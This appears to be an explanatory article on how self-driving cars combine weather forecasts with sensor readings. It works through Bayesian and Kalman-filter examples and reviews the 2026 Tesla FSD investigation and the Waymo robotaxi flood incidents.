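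The suspected defect is in warning software that Tesla added when it began to drop radar in mid-2021, which is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer work properly. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

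Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting had eliminated the problem with glare. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know which cars had that feature.

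NHTSA then sent Tesla a letter of 24 requests on July 2, 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another request seeks everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of cameras. The letter does not reveal the document's contents.

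Tesla was to answer by August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the answers, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and on the individual crashes. The answer on detection distances was still due in August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way.

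These findings are damaging for Tesla's warning system and somewhat less damaging for cameras in general. A camera-only car that reliably recognised fog could slow down or stop, as a careful driver would. But its software would have to judge the quality of the images from the images themselves, even when they are poor. A second kind of sensor provides an independent check, and radar is well suited to detecting a moving vehicle ahead in dust or fog, which FSD failed to do in the additional crashes.

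Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a crash rate for fog or glare, because the number of miles the cars drove in those conditions is missing. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The July letter asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather, so even complete answers would leave the crash rate in fog unknown.

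### How much extra sensors could add

Extra sensors help most when cameras can't detect a hazard, such as a stopped truck in glare or a pedestrian in the dark. They can also keep a car under control long enough to stop. Miller describes a Waymo robotaxi in dense San Francisco fog that found a safe place to pull over instead of finishing its trip.

Extra sensors add much less once the system has detected the hazard. The planners in Seyam and colleagues' simulated crashes had usually detected the other vehicle, and the Waymo car that drove on after detecting floodwater in April 2026 carried cameras, lidar and radar. Another standard camera, lidar or radar would add almost no information about the depth of opaque water.

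To measure the benefit of more sensors, engineers would need to know how often two sensors fail at the same moment on the same object. They can't calculate this by multiplying the separate failure rates, because heavy snow can affect all the sensors at once. They would also need to know how far away each sensor detects the same target in fog of a stated density, and the error in any estimate of water depth.

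A company whose cars carry all three sensors could measure much of this without extra risk. It could retrain the same software for each combination of sensors, then replay recordings from fog, glare and heavy rain with the lidar removed, then the radar. Without the retraining, a collapse like BEVFusion's could distort the result. The company could then use interactive simulation to estimate how many of the missed detections would have led to a crash.

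## How fusion weighs a forecast against an observation

Extra sensors and prior information, such as a weather forecast, help only if the software gives each a sensible weight. Suppose a robotaxi is approaching a dip in the road where water sometimes collects. The forecast implies a dry road, but a sensor indicates water. The numbers in this example are made up, but the formulas are standard.

### The same alarm on a dry day and in a storm

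Bayes' rule gives the probability of a flood once a detector has raised an alarm:

*P*(flood | alarm) = *P*(alarm | flood) × *P*(flood) / *P*(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given", and *P*(flood) is the prior, the probability of a flood before the alarm. Suppose the detector raises an alarm at 90% of flooded dips and 1% of dry ones. On an ordinary day, 0.1% of dips are flooded.

Out of 100,000 dips, 100 are then flooded and 99,900 are dry. The detector raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is correct is 90 in 1,089, or 8.3%.

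During a storm, the weather service's warning might raise the prior probability of a flood to 5%. The same detector, with the same error rates, would then give 4,500 correct alarms and 950 false ones, so the probability of a flood after an alarm would be 83%.

An alarm is 90 times as likely at a flooded dip as at a dry one, so it multiplies the odds of a flood by 90. An alarm from a second detector of the same quality multiplies the odds by 90 again if the two detectors' errors are independent.

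| Prior | Detector silent | One alarm | Two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.00001% | 0.009% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 8.3% | 89% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 83% | 99.8% |

In the first row, the prior is far too confident. The software puts the chance of a flood at one in a million, and even two independent alarms raise it to only 0.8%. If the software put the chance at exactly zero, no number of alarms could raise it.

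### When two detectors share their errors

Now suppose the second detector makes exactly the same errors as the first, perhaps because both networks learned from the same images. Its alarm adds no information, so the probability stays at 8.3%. Software that treated the detectors' errors as independent would wrongly calculate 89%.

More realistically, the detectors share some of their errors. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, its alarm raises the probability from 8.3% to only 14%.

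Shared misses are more dangerous than shared false alarms. If neither detector goes off during the storm, software that treats them as independent calculates a 0.05% chance of a flood. If the second detector always gives the same result as the first, the correct figure is 0.5%, ten times as high.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how often camera and lidar detectors miss the same objects. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes recordings, which contained 187,544 labelled objects. The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If these misses had been independent, about 21% of the objects would have gone undetected by both, but the actual figure was 31.2%.

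Distance explains some of the overlap in misses, since faraway objects are hard for both sensors to detect. But even within 10 metres, both detectors missed 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent. The overall figures don't show how often a car would miss something in its path, because the labels include many distant objects.

### Combining a forecast depth with a measured depth

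A car also needs to estimate how deep the water is. The Kalman filter is the usual tool for combining a predicted quantity with a measured one. It predicts the quantity, corrects the prediction with a new measurement, and then repeats both steps. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) derive the filter from Bayes' rule in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, assuming that errors follow a bell curve.

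With *P* for the variance of the forecast (its standard deviation squared) and *R* for the variance of the measurement, the correction is

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

estimate = forecast + *K* × (measurement − forecast)

*K* is the weight of the measurement, between 0 and 1. A precise forecast makes it small and a precise sensor makes it large.

Suppose the forecast depth is 0 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and a sensor measures 30 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The variances are 4 and 100, so *K* is 4/104, or about 4%. The new estimate is 1.2 cm.

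The filter's uncertainty is just as misleading. The update still estimates that the road is almost dry, and it reduces the standard deviation of that estimate to slightly below 2 cm. The new variance depends on *P* and *R* but not on the gap between forecast and measurement, so a reading of 1 cm would have left the same uncertainty as the reading of 30 cm.

If the forecast had a standard deviation of 20 cm instead, *K* would be 80% and the estimate would be 24 cm. The sensor and its reading are the same in both cases, so the estimates differ only because of the standard deviation assigned to the forecast.

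### Gating can discard a correct measurement

Many filters first check whether a measurement is plausible, a step called gating. They calculate the squared gap between measurement and forecast, relative to the variance that both together should produce:

*d*² = (measurement − forecast)² / (*P* + *R*)

If the two variances are right, *d*² for a single quantity exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time. In the flood example it is 900/104, or 8.65. A filter with a 99% gate therefore discards the measurement, and the estimate stays at 0 cm. Unless the forecast changes, the filter will also discard every later reading of 30 cm.

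Gates are useful because they reject faulty readings. *FusionCore* (2026), which describes a filter for mobile robots, gives the example of a GPS position that jumps by 500 metres. The jump has a *d*² of 60,505, and the limit for a three-dimensional position is 16.27. The filter is right to ignore it, because a robot can't travel that far between two readings. But water can appear on a road that was dry an hour ago, and the formula does not distinguish between a broken sensor and a changed road.

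Loosening the gate would hardly help. *FusionCore* sets a limit of 10.83 for the robot's heading, which is a single quantity. The flood reading would pass at that limit, but the estimate would still be only 1.2 cm.

Some filters keep the outlier but reduce its influence. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) multiplies the measurement variance by the ratio of *d*² to the gate's limit whenever *d*² exceeds that limit. In the flood example, this would reduce the estimate from 1.2 to 0.9 cm. A reading of 60 cm would produce an estimate of 0.5 cm. The filter responds less as the measured water gets deeper, which is sensible if the sensor is faulty but dangerous if the flood is real.

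Other filters adjust their variances when the gaps stay too large. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025), on locating moving devices by radio, scales the forecast noise and the measurement noise by the same factor, up to two. If both variances in the flood example doubled, *d*² would fall to 4.33 and the reading would pass. Its weight would still be 4%, because *K* depends only on the ratio between the variances. To give the reading more weight, the filter has to increase the forecast variance relative to the measurement variance.

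Gating can also hide the problem from engineers who check the filter later. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the gaps between forecast and measurement that pass the gate no longer follow the expected distribution, even when all the filter's assumptions hold. If the filter discards every reading of 30 cm, the remaining readings will agree well with the forecast of a dry road. Engineers therefore need to log the rejected measurements too, and look especially closely at any run of them that differs from the forecast in the same direction.

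### Old information should lose weight

A forecast can be accurate when someone makes it and badly wrong an hour later. The Kalman filter allows for this by adding some variance at every prediction step. If the true depth changes at random, the variance after time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = *P*(0) + *q* × *t*

where *q* is the variance added per minute. Suppose another car found the dip dry, to within 2 cm, and heavy rain then began. The table uses a *q* of 40 cm² per minute and a new reading of 30 cm.

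| Age of the dry report | Its standard deviation | Weight of the new reading | *d*² | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 2 cm | 4% | 8.65 (discarded) | 0 cm |
| 1 minute | 7 cm | 31% | 6.25 | 9 cm |
| 5 minutes | 14 cm | 67% | 2.96 | 20 cm |
| 10 minutes | 20 cm | 80% | 1.79 | 24 cm |
| 60 minutes | 49 cm | 96% | 0.36 | 29 cm |

After ten minutes, the old report's standard deviation is about 20 cm, as in the earlier calculation. The reading passes the gate and largely determines the estimate.

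Engineers have to choose *q*, and no single value suits all conditions. A value suited to a dry afternoon would leave the estimate relying on an outdated report during a cloudburst, while one suited to a cloudburst would make the estimate follow every noisy reading on a dry day. Engineers could vary *q* with measured rainfall, but it would also have to reflect how quickly each dip fills and drains.

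Adding variance also doesn't change the depth the forecast predicts. The old report still centres on 0 cm, however uncertain it becomes, so without a new measurement the best estimate remains a dry road. In a storm, a better model would raise the predicted depth as well as the variance.

The gate is also less effective when the forecast is very uncertain. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 20 cm, the filter accepts any reading within about 58 cm of the forecast, so passing the gate is poor evidence that a reading is correct. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) handles this by not declaring new faults when the forecast is too uncertain.

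The effect of a weather alert should fade in a similar way, with the prior returning to its ordinary value. Suppose the extra flood risk halves every two hours after a storm. Six hours later, the prior has fallen from 5% to 0.7%, and an alarm from the detector means a 39% chance of a flood instead of 83%. The half-life should depend on how fast the water drains, since a dip in the road can stay flooded long after the rain stops and the official alert ends.

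### Testing whether the forecast is wrong

A gate treats a large gap between the forecast and the observation as a sensor error, but a wrong forecast could equally cause the gap. Statisticians call a wrong forecast of this kind prior-data conflict. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, write that it exists when the data give little or no support to the values that are likely under the prior.

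They propose first checking whether the data fit the assumed model of how measurements arise. For the flooded road, this could mean checking whether repeated readings scatter by about 10 cm, the amount given in the sensor's specification. Testing the prior makes sense only if the measurement model passes this check.

The second check asks how surprising the data would be if the prior were right. For bell curves, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one is

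*p* = 2 × (1 − Φ(|measurement − forecast| / √(*P* + *R*)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. In the flood example, *p* is 0.3% for the precise forecast and 18% for the vague one. The fraction inside the formula is the square root of *d*², so this is the gate's own calculation. A gate uses the result to throw out the measurement, while Evans and Moshonov use it to question the prior.

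When there is a conflict, they recommend repeating the calculation with a prior that contains almost no information, to see whether the conflict matters in practice. On the flooded road, this changes the answer from 1.2 cm to 30 cm, so the conflict does matter.

Their preferred remedy is more data, because the influence of any ordinary prior fades as measurements accumulate. If the gate is off and the forecast stays at 0 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, it takes 25 independent readings of 30 cm to raise the estimate to 15 cm. At ten readings a second, a car at 40 mph covers about 45 metres in that time and then needs another 23 metres to brake. The readings are also unlikely to be independent, since the same reflection could distort every one.

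Replacing the prior is quicker but more controversial. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) suggests preparing a series of increasingly vague priors before any data arrive, then moving through them until the conflict disappears, though it acknowledges that there is no definitive method. According to *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019), widening a prior just to avoid a conflict biases the analysis. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) notes that the result of a conflict check can depend on which of several equivalent summaries of the data a statistician uses.

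It seems better for a car to allow for a failed forecast from the start. Suppose engineers give the dry forecast a 5% chance of having failed, in which case its standard deviation is 20 cm instead of 2 cm. By Bayes' rule, the 30 cm reading raises that chance to 42%. The average estimate is then about 11 cm, which describes the road poorly because the road is probably either almost dry or under roughly 24 cm of water. An ordinary Kalman filter can't represent these two possibilities separately because its estimate is a single bell curve, as Gammelli and colleagues note. Filters that keep many sample values can represent both, but they require more computation.

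### Combining estimates when nobody knows what they share

Two reports of a dry road may come from the same weather bulletin. If the fusion software doesn't account for this, it counts the bulletin twice and assigns too much confidence to the dry-road estimate.

Covariance intersection is a method for combining estimates whose errors may be related in an unknown way. For two estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ with variances *P*₁ and *P*₂, it calculates

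1/*P* = *w*/*P*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*P*₂

*x* = *P* × (*w* × *x*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *x*₂/*P*₂)

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1, usually the one that makes the combined uncertainty smallest. The two weights add up to 1, so the method never counts shared information twice. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates this with two estimates that both have a variance of 1. If they were independent, combining them would halve the variance, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

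Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no other method gives a tighter safe bound for two estimates when nothing is known about how their errors are related. With three or more estimates, a better method may exist. But the method is pessimistic, according to *State Estimation* (2026), because it can't benefit from any independent information in the sources. Engineers can recover some of that benefit by measuring the overlap between sources, as Cao and colleagues did for camera and lidar.

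Covariance intersection protects against counting evidence twice, but not against an overconfident forecast, because it also assumes that each source's reported uncertainty is accurate. On the flooded road, minimizing the variance puts all the weight on the forecast, whose variance is 4, compared with 100 for the observation. The resulting depth is 0 cm, even worse than the Kalman filter's 1.2 cm.

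### Zadeh's counterexample

An ordinary probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting a source assign part of its belief to "don't know". A camera program blinded by glare could assign 70% to "don't know" instead of outputting a guess.

To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their beliefs, removes every combination that contradicts itself and scales up what is left until it totals 100%. Lotfi Zadeh found a case in which this goes badly wrong. Applied to the flooded road, it could look like this:

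- The camera program gives 90% to a dry road and 10% to a thin film of water.
- The lidar program gives 90% to deep water and 10% to a thin film.

The thin film is the only explanation that both programs support, and the product of their beliefs in it is 1%. The other 99% is contradictory, so the rule discards it and scales the 1% up to 100%. The car would then treat the thin film as certain, although both programs rated it unlikely, and would probably drive on. If both programs had given the thin film 0.1% instead of 10%, the result would still be 100%. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes a result that doesn't depend on the input numbers as especially hard to accept in practical fusion.

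Other rules treat the contradiction differently. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several of them using Zadeh's numbers, and the table shows three of its results in terms of the road example.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Dempster | Thin film 100% |
| Yager | Don't know 99%, thin film 1% |
| Dubois and Prade | Dry or deep water 81%, dry or thin film 9%, deep water or thin film 9%, thin film 1% |

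Yager's rule gives the most useful answer for a car, since a high "don't know" value could be a reason to slow down. Philippe Smets proposed leaving the contradiction in the result instead of scaling it away, because the true answer may be missing from the list. For example, the surface might be black ice.

Defenders of Dempster's rule say that engineers should check the level of conflict before they use its result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that any limit would be arbitrary. With a limit of 0.7, for example, a system would reject a result at a conflict of 0.7001 but accept one at 0.6999. The objection is true but not very strong, since a 99% gate is equally arbitrary and engineers still find gates useful. The paper also promotes a rival rule. Rolf Haenni defended Dempster's rule with a version of Zadeh's example in which several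 explanations can be true at once. *DSmT* replies that this is no longer Zadeh's problem.

Much of the trouble comes from the zero probabilities that the camera program gave deep water and the lidar program gave a dry road. Multiplying ordinary probabilities would produce the same absurd certainty. If each program shifts one percentage point from the thin film to the explanation it had ruled out, the combined belief in each of the three explanations becomes about one-third. This result fairly reflects the strong disagreement between the two programs and leaves a large enough chance of deep water to justify stopping.

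### Whether learned fusion does this reliably

Fusion networks contain no explicit Kalman gain or gate. They learn from examples how much weight to give each input, so experiments are needed to determine whether they handle a contradiction sensibly.

Fusion networks can learn, to some extent, how reliable each sensor is. Cao and colleagues argue that nobody can inspect the weights inside such a network before it goes on the road, so they built an explicit map of reliability. For every patch of ground around the car, the map gives one score for the camera and one for the lidar, based on distance, direction and the density of lidar points. They added the map to four trained networks and retrained only the part that fuses the data.

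The detection score, out of 100, rose by 1.3 points for the TransFusion network and by 1.1 for BEVFusion. The same retraining without the map improved BEVFusion by only 0.3, and a random map made it slightly worse, so BEVFusion had evidently not learned everything it could about when to rely on each sensor. GAFusion, which already adapts its fusion more closely to the scene, gained only 0.1, which could be chance. These gains are modest, and the map does not account for weather or lighting, so we can learn little from the experiment about fog or a flooded street.

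*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that current models depend heavily on the camera, and that fixed fusion can't respond to a gradual loss of sensor quality before perception fails badly. It recommends measuring disagreement between the sensors while the car is driving and using it as a signal of reliability.

*Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) criticises fusion methods that assume both sensors supply valid data everywhere. In its example, a reflection in a mirror can appear as an object in the camera data and as empty space in the lidar data. The proposed network can learn to suppress distance information where the sensors disagree while keeping information about what kind of object is there.

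Engineers can also put the conflict check outside the network, where they can inspect it. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026) describes a program that matches lidar, radar and camera detections using stated thresholds and reliabilities, then checks each object for contradictions. 2D camera detections can add details such as colour to an object but can't change its position. This design makes the weighting easier to audit, though someone still has to choose good thresholds.

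Using a weather forecast raises a further problem beyond disagreement between sensors, because a network's weights already contain a prior from its training data. Suppose 0.1% of the training scenes are flooded and the network's probabilities are perfectly accurate for such data. When it detects signs of water, it outputs an 8.3% probability of flooding. In a storm, the correct probability given the same signs is 83%, but the network can't produce it unless the storm is one of its inputs or another program corrects the output.

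The opposite error is possible too. If engineers raise the share of flooded scenes in training from 0.1% to 5%, the network will output 83% on an ordinary day, when the right answer is 8.3%. Multiplying the network's output odds by the ratio of the real prior odds to those in the training data corrects both errors. This works only if flooded and dry roads look the same to the sensors as they did in training, and heavy rain can change that.

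### From a belief to a decision

Fusion estimates how likely the road is to be flooded, but that estimate alone does not determine how the car should respond. At a flood probability of 8.3%, the road is probably dry, but the car should still stop if driving into a flood is much worse than stopping unnecessarily.

Suppose entering a flood costs 100 times as much as a needless stop. If the probability of a flood is *p*, driving on has an expected cost of 100*p* and stopping has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Stopping is cheaper when

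100*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/101

which is about 1%. At 8.3%, the expected cost of driving on is 8.3, compared with 0.9 for stopping, so the car should stop.

On an ordinary day, about 11 of every 12 of these stops will be unnecessary, and passengers and other drivers may well complain. But across 1,000 dips, a car that stops at every alarm makes about ten needless stops and drives into an average of 0.1 floods, for an expected loss of roughly 20. A car that ignores the alarms drives into one flood, for an expected loss of 100.

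The threshold for stopping depends on how harmful a needless stop is compared with driving into a flood. In a fast lane, stopping can be so dangerous that driving into a flood is only ten times worse. The threshold then rises to 9.1%, and a car that estimates the same 8.3% probability of a flood should keep going.

The rule also can't correct for a badly overconfident forecast. Suppose the car can safely cross up to 15 cm of water. With the precise forecast, the Kalman filter's estimate of 1.2 cm implies a chance of less than one in a billion that the water is deeper than 15 cm, so the car would drive on at almost any threshold. With the vague forecast, the chance is 84%. If engineers assume a 5% chance that the precise forecast has failed, the chance that the water is too deep is 36%, and the car stops.

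Slowing down to take another measurement may be better than either stopping at once or driving on. If a second, independent detector doesn't detect a flood after the first has raised an alarm, the probability of a flood drops from 8.3% to 0.9%, just below the threshold. The car could then continue, avoiding nearly all the needless stops. If the second detector makes the same errors as the first, it will raise the same false alarm, and the extra measurement won't help.

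## What the robotaxi floods of 2026 show

Waymo's cars had to choose many times in 2026 whether to drive on or stop at water, and they sometimes chose wrongly in each direction. They drove into floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta, while in Austin and San Francisco they stopped in front of water and blocked lanes that other drivers could still use. The table sorts the main events by forecast, sensing, response and operating limits, as far as the public evidence allows.

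| Event | Weather forecast or alert | Sensing | Response | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, April 20 | Unknown | Detected possibly impassable water | Slowed but drove on | Allowed the car on that road |
| Atlanta, May 20 | No official alert yet, according to Waymo | Unclear | At least two cars got stuck in water | No restriction had taken effect |
| San Francisco, November 18 | Waymo had tracked the storm for hours | Some cars evidently detected water | Stopped in traffic lanes | Fewer cars, but service continued |
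| San Francisco, November 23 | Heavy rain and very high tides expected | Not tested | None needed | Service suspended in advance |

### San Antonio: the car had detected the water

The April 20 incident was the second in San Antonio that month. On April 4, an empty Waymo car ended up in high water at a city junction, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). On April 20, a storm dropped 4.42 inches of rain (about 11 cm) on the city's airport, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). Another empty car drove onto a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, and the current swept it into Salado Creek. Crews took four days to recover it.

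Waymo has disclosed more about what the car detected in this flood incident than in any other. It told NHTSA that the car had identified the water as potentially untraversable before driving on at reduced speed. The failure therefore came after perception, in how the system judged the danger or acted on it.

Waymo left the "cause" field of the form blank, but it described the defect as limited to "higher speed roadways", which may be a clue. Stopping in a fast lane risks a rear-end crash, so engineers might have required stronger evidence of a flood before letting the car stop there. Alternatively, the car may have underestimated the depth, or its software may have treated slowing down as enough precaution for any water.

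On the day of the incident, Waymo applied an interim remedy to its whole fleet. It tightened weather restrictions and changed the cars' maps to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days after the incident, its safety board decided on a recall. The recall, number 26E026, covers 3,791 driving systems, apparently those of every Waymo car then able to drive without a human. Waymo owns all of them.

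Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the interim remedy as a software update that addressed the issue, which makes it sound more complete than it was. The update changed where and when the cars could drive, but Waymo described no change to what a car does once it has detected deep water.

In a letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo does not appear to have made that report public by early December, although it may exist. Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones moved faster. In a later filing to NHTSA, the company described software that recognises those zones better and slows the car when it may be in one, and said it began resuming freeway driving on June 25.

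Waymo paused its freeway service in May partly to improve its software for flooded roads, according to S&P Global's *Waymo pauses US freeway robo-taxis to update software*. The company may therefore have added some of those improvements to its cars without describing them publicly.

### Atlanta: the water came before the alert

The interim remedy had been in place for a month when a sudden downpour hit Atlanta on the afternoon of May 20. Debris had clogged storm drains, and the water submerged several ordinary cars and closed part of a downtown highway. An empty Waymo car got stuck in standing water. In a company statement cited in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo explained that the National Weather Service had not yet issued a warning, watch or advisory. Waymo's other internal triggers had not taken effect either.

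Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that official alerts were "just one of the inputs in our weather monitoring". If so, a late alert alone can't explain why the car was there, because the other inputs also didn't lead Waymo to restrict the fleet in time.

Until a restriction is triggered, the car has to detect the water and respond correctly by itself, and the interim remedy had not changed that part of the system. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather service would forecast.

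The newspaper's videographer, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in another Waymo car during the storm, and her account suggests several different faults. Her car got stuck three times:

1. It tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church parking lot. A remote agent had to reverse it out.
2. It drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a halt, and pulled itself out after five to ten minutes.
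3. Under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water while cars in the other lane were getting through. An agent had to reverse it again.

The second case looks most like a sensing failure, since the San Antonio car had at least slowed down. Knudsen concluded that her car couldn't sense the water ahead. Waymo (2022) acknowledges that its cameras pick up reflections from wet roads, and these can make water harder to identify. But the car may instead have detected the water and judged it shallow, and a passenger couldn't tell which had happened.

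The car's choice of lane under the bridge is consistent with the difficulty of measuring water depth, although the traffic in the other lane was a clue that the car did not use. The parking lot is a different problem. Waymo wrote in 2019 that its cars were designed to come to a safe stop when the weather suddenly became too severe, but in Atlanta the car chose to stop in a place that was under water.

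The defect that Waymo reported in its recall applies only to faster roads, but Knudsen's car got stuck in a parking lot and on city streets. A final remedy that covers only this defect might leave such cases unrepaired.

Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta and, because of forecast storms, paused it in Texas, according to the Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). By May 25 it had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). San Antonio had been without service since late April, according to Claims Journal.

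### San Francisco: too little restriction, then a full pause

A Waymo spokesperson said that the company had monitored the November 18 storm for hours, reduced the number of cars on the road and stayed in contact with emergency officials, according to Infobae. Downtown San Francisco received 2.31 inches of rain that day, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly as much as it averages in all of November.

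At about 10:20 am, water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still passable. At about the same time, a passenger elsewhere in the city posted that he had been in a Waymo car for an hour and a half, that it had pulled over more than ten times, and that he could no longer reach support staff.

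Another car stopped at a flooded junction on Fell Street with a passenger inside. Remote staff took half an hour to move it into the right-hand lane. The mayor counted at least five stuck Waymo cars in all. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service shortly after 11 am and resumed it the next day.

The Oak Street car evidently detected something it would not drive through, so this failure differs from the one in San Antonio. The same thing happened in Austin in early May, when a Waymo car blocked North Lamar Boulevard because of water on the road. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that, according to witnesses, human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble.

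There is little evidence that Waymo overcorrected after San Antonio, because the interim remedy did not change how a car responds to water and the Austin car stopped only about two weeks after Waymo introduced the remedy. Waymo's cars may always have been more likely to stop on slower streets. By November the company had had six months to change its software, but it has not said what it changed.

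Refusing to drive through the water was not clearly wrong either. Fifteen minutes after the Oak Street video, San Francisco firefighters were rescuing two people from cars stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city, and the water reached about three feet in part of the Mission District. A car that can't measure depth has good reason to stop. The mistake was stopping where it blocked the shallowest lane, and Waymo contributed to that mistake by keeping cars on the streets as the water rose.

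Five days later, Waymo suspended service before the storms arrived, starting at 4 am on November 23 after several days of discussions with the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company cited forecasts of heavy rain, exceptionally high tides and official advice against nonessential travel.

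By then the forecast rain and wind had become milder than the mayor had first warned, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*. But the tides could still flood low-lying streets with little or no rain, so the milder forecast alone doesn't make the pause a mistake.

Waymo paused service again in Los Angeles on December 1. The Los Angeles Times' *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026) reports that the company parked its robotaxis while it monitored conditions.

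### Did weather alerts override the sensors?

The robotaxis may have driven into floodwater because their software gave more weight to the weather service than to their own sensors. A car's sensors would have detected the water, but its software would have treated the road as passable because there was no alert. A Kalman filter can make this error when its forecast is overconfident, so the explanation is technically plausible.

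To show that the alert status contributed to the car's wrong response, investigators would need evidence that the sensors detected the water, that the software used the alert status when it judged the road, and that the car would have acted differently under a different alert status. The San Antonio filing provides only the first. It describes a detection followed by a wrong response and does not mention an alert, or the absence of one, as a reason.

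In Atlanta there was no alert to override anything, but its absence could still have had an effect if the software treated it as evidence of a dry road. When a flood detector raises an alarm, a flood is much less likely if there is no storm warning than if there is one, so a car that lacked the warning could have underestimated the danger without ignoring its sensors. However, Waymo has described the alerts only as a way to decide where and when its fleet should operate, and has not said that its cars use them to assess the road ahead.

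The San Francisco evidence suggests that no override occurred. The forecast and the water on the street were both reasons for caution, and the cars on Oak Street and Fell Street stopped.

So the public record does not support the claim that an alert cancelled an observation in any of these incidents. It supports a narrower criticism, which is that Waymo relied on weather restrictions to keep its cars away from floods before it had shown that the cars could handle floods the restrictions missed. Several undisclosed facts could change this assessment:

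- the depth and flood probability that the San Antonio car estimated, and the values at which it would have stopped
- whether alerts, rainfall or maps of flood-prone roads affect a car's own estimate, or only where it may drive
- what Waymo's other triggers are, and how close they came to taking effect in Atlanta
- how far Waymo reduced its fleet on November 18, and which software the remaining cars ran
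- how many flooded roads its cars have handled correctly

Waymo could test the override explanation by replaying the San Antonio sensor data twice, once with a flash flood warning in force and once without. If the planned action stayed the same, the warning had no effect on it. If the car stopped only with the warning, the missing warning would be part of the cause.

Two cars ended up in high water in San Antonio within 16 days, which is worrying. As with the school buses, though, nobody can judge how common the fault is without the last item on the list.

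### How much notice the warnings gave

The National Weather Service issues a flash flood watch when conditions favour flooding and a warning when flooding is imminent or has begun. Forecasters judge warnings by how long before the flood they arrive (the lead time), the share of floods that occur without a warning, and the share of warnings that are false alarms.

Waymo had very different amounts of notice of the 2026 storms. In Atlanta, if Waymo's account is right, the flooding began before the warning came. On November 18 Waymo had hours of notice but suspended service about 40 minutes after cars got stuck. On November 23 it suspended service when tidal flooding was expected to begin, more than a day before the heaviest rain was due. These cases are too few to estimate a miss rate.

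A national average for warnings would not give a fleet its answer either. The fleet needs enough notice to finish trips and park, and a warning that arrives later than that is of limited use. If *m* is the share of floods that come without any warning, and *l* is the share of the remaining floods for which the warning comes too late, then the cars will still be on the road for

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *l*

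of all floods. Suppose a fifth of floods come without a warning and a quarter of the rest come with too little notice. The cars would then have to handle 40% of floods with their own sensors and planner. These numbers are invented, but the result shows why even fairly good warnings can't replace a correct response at the water's edge.

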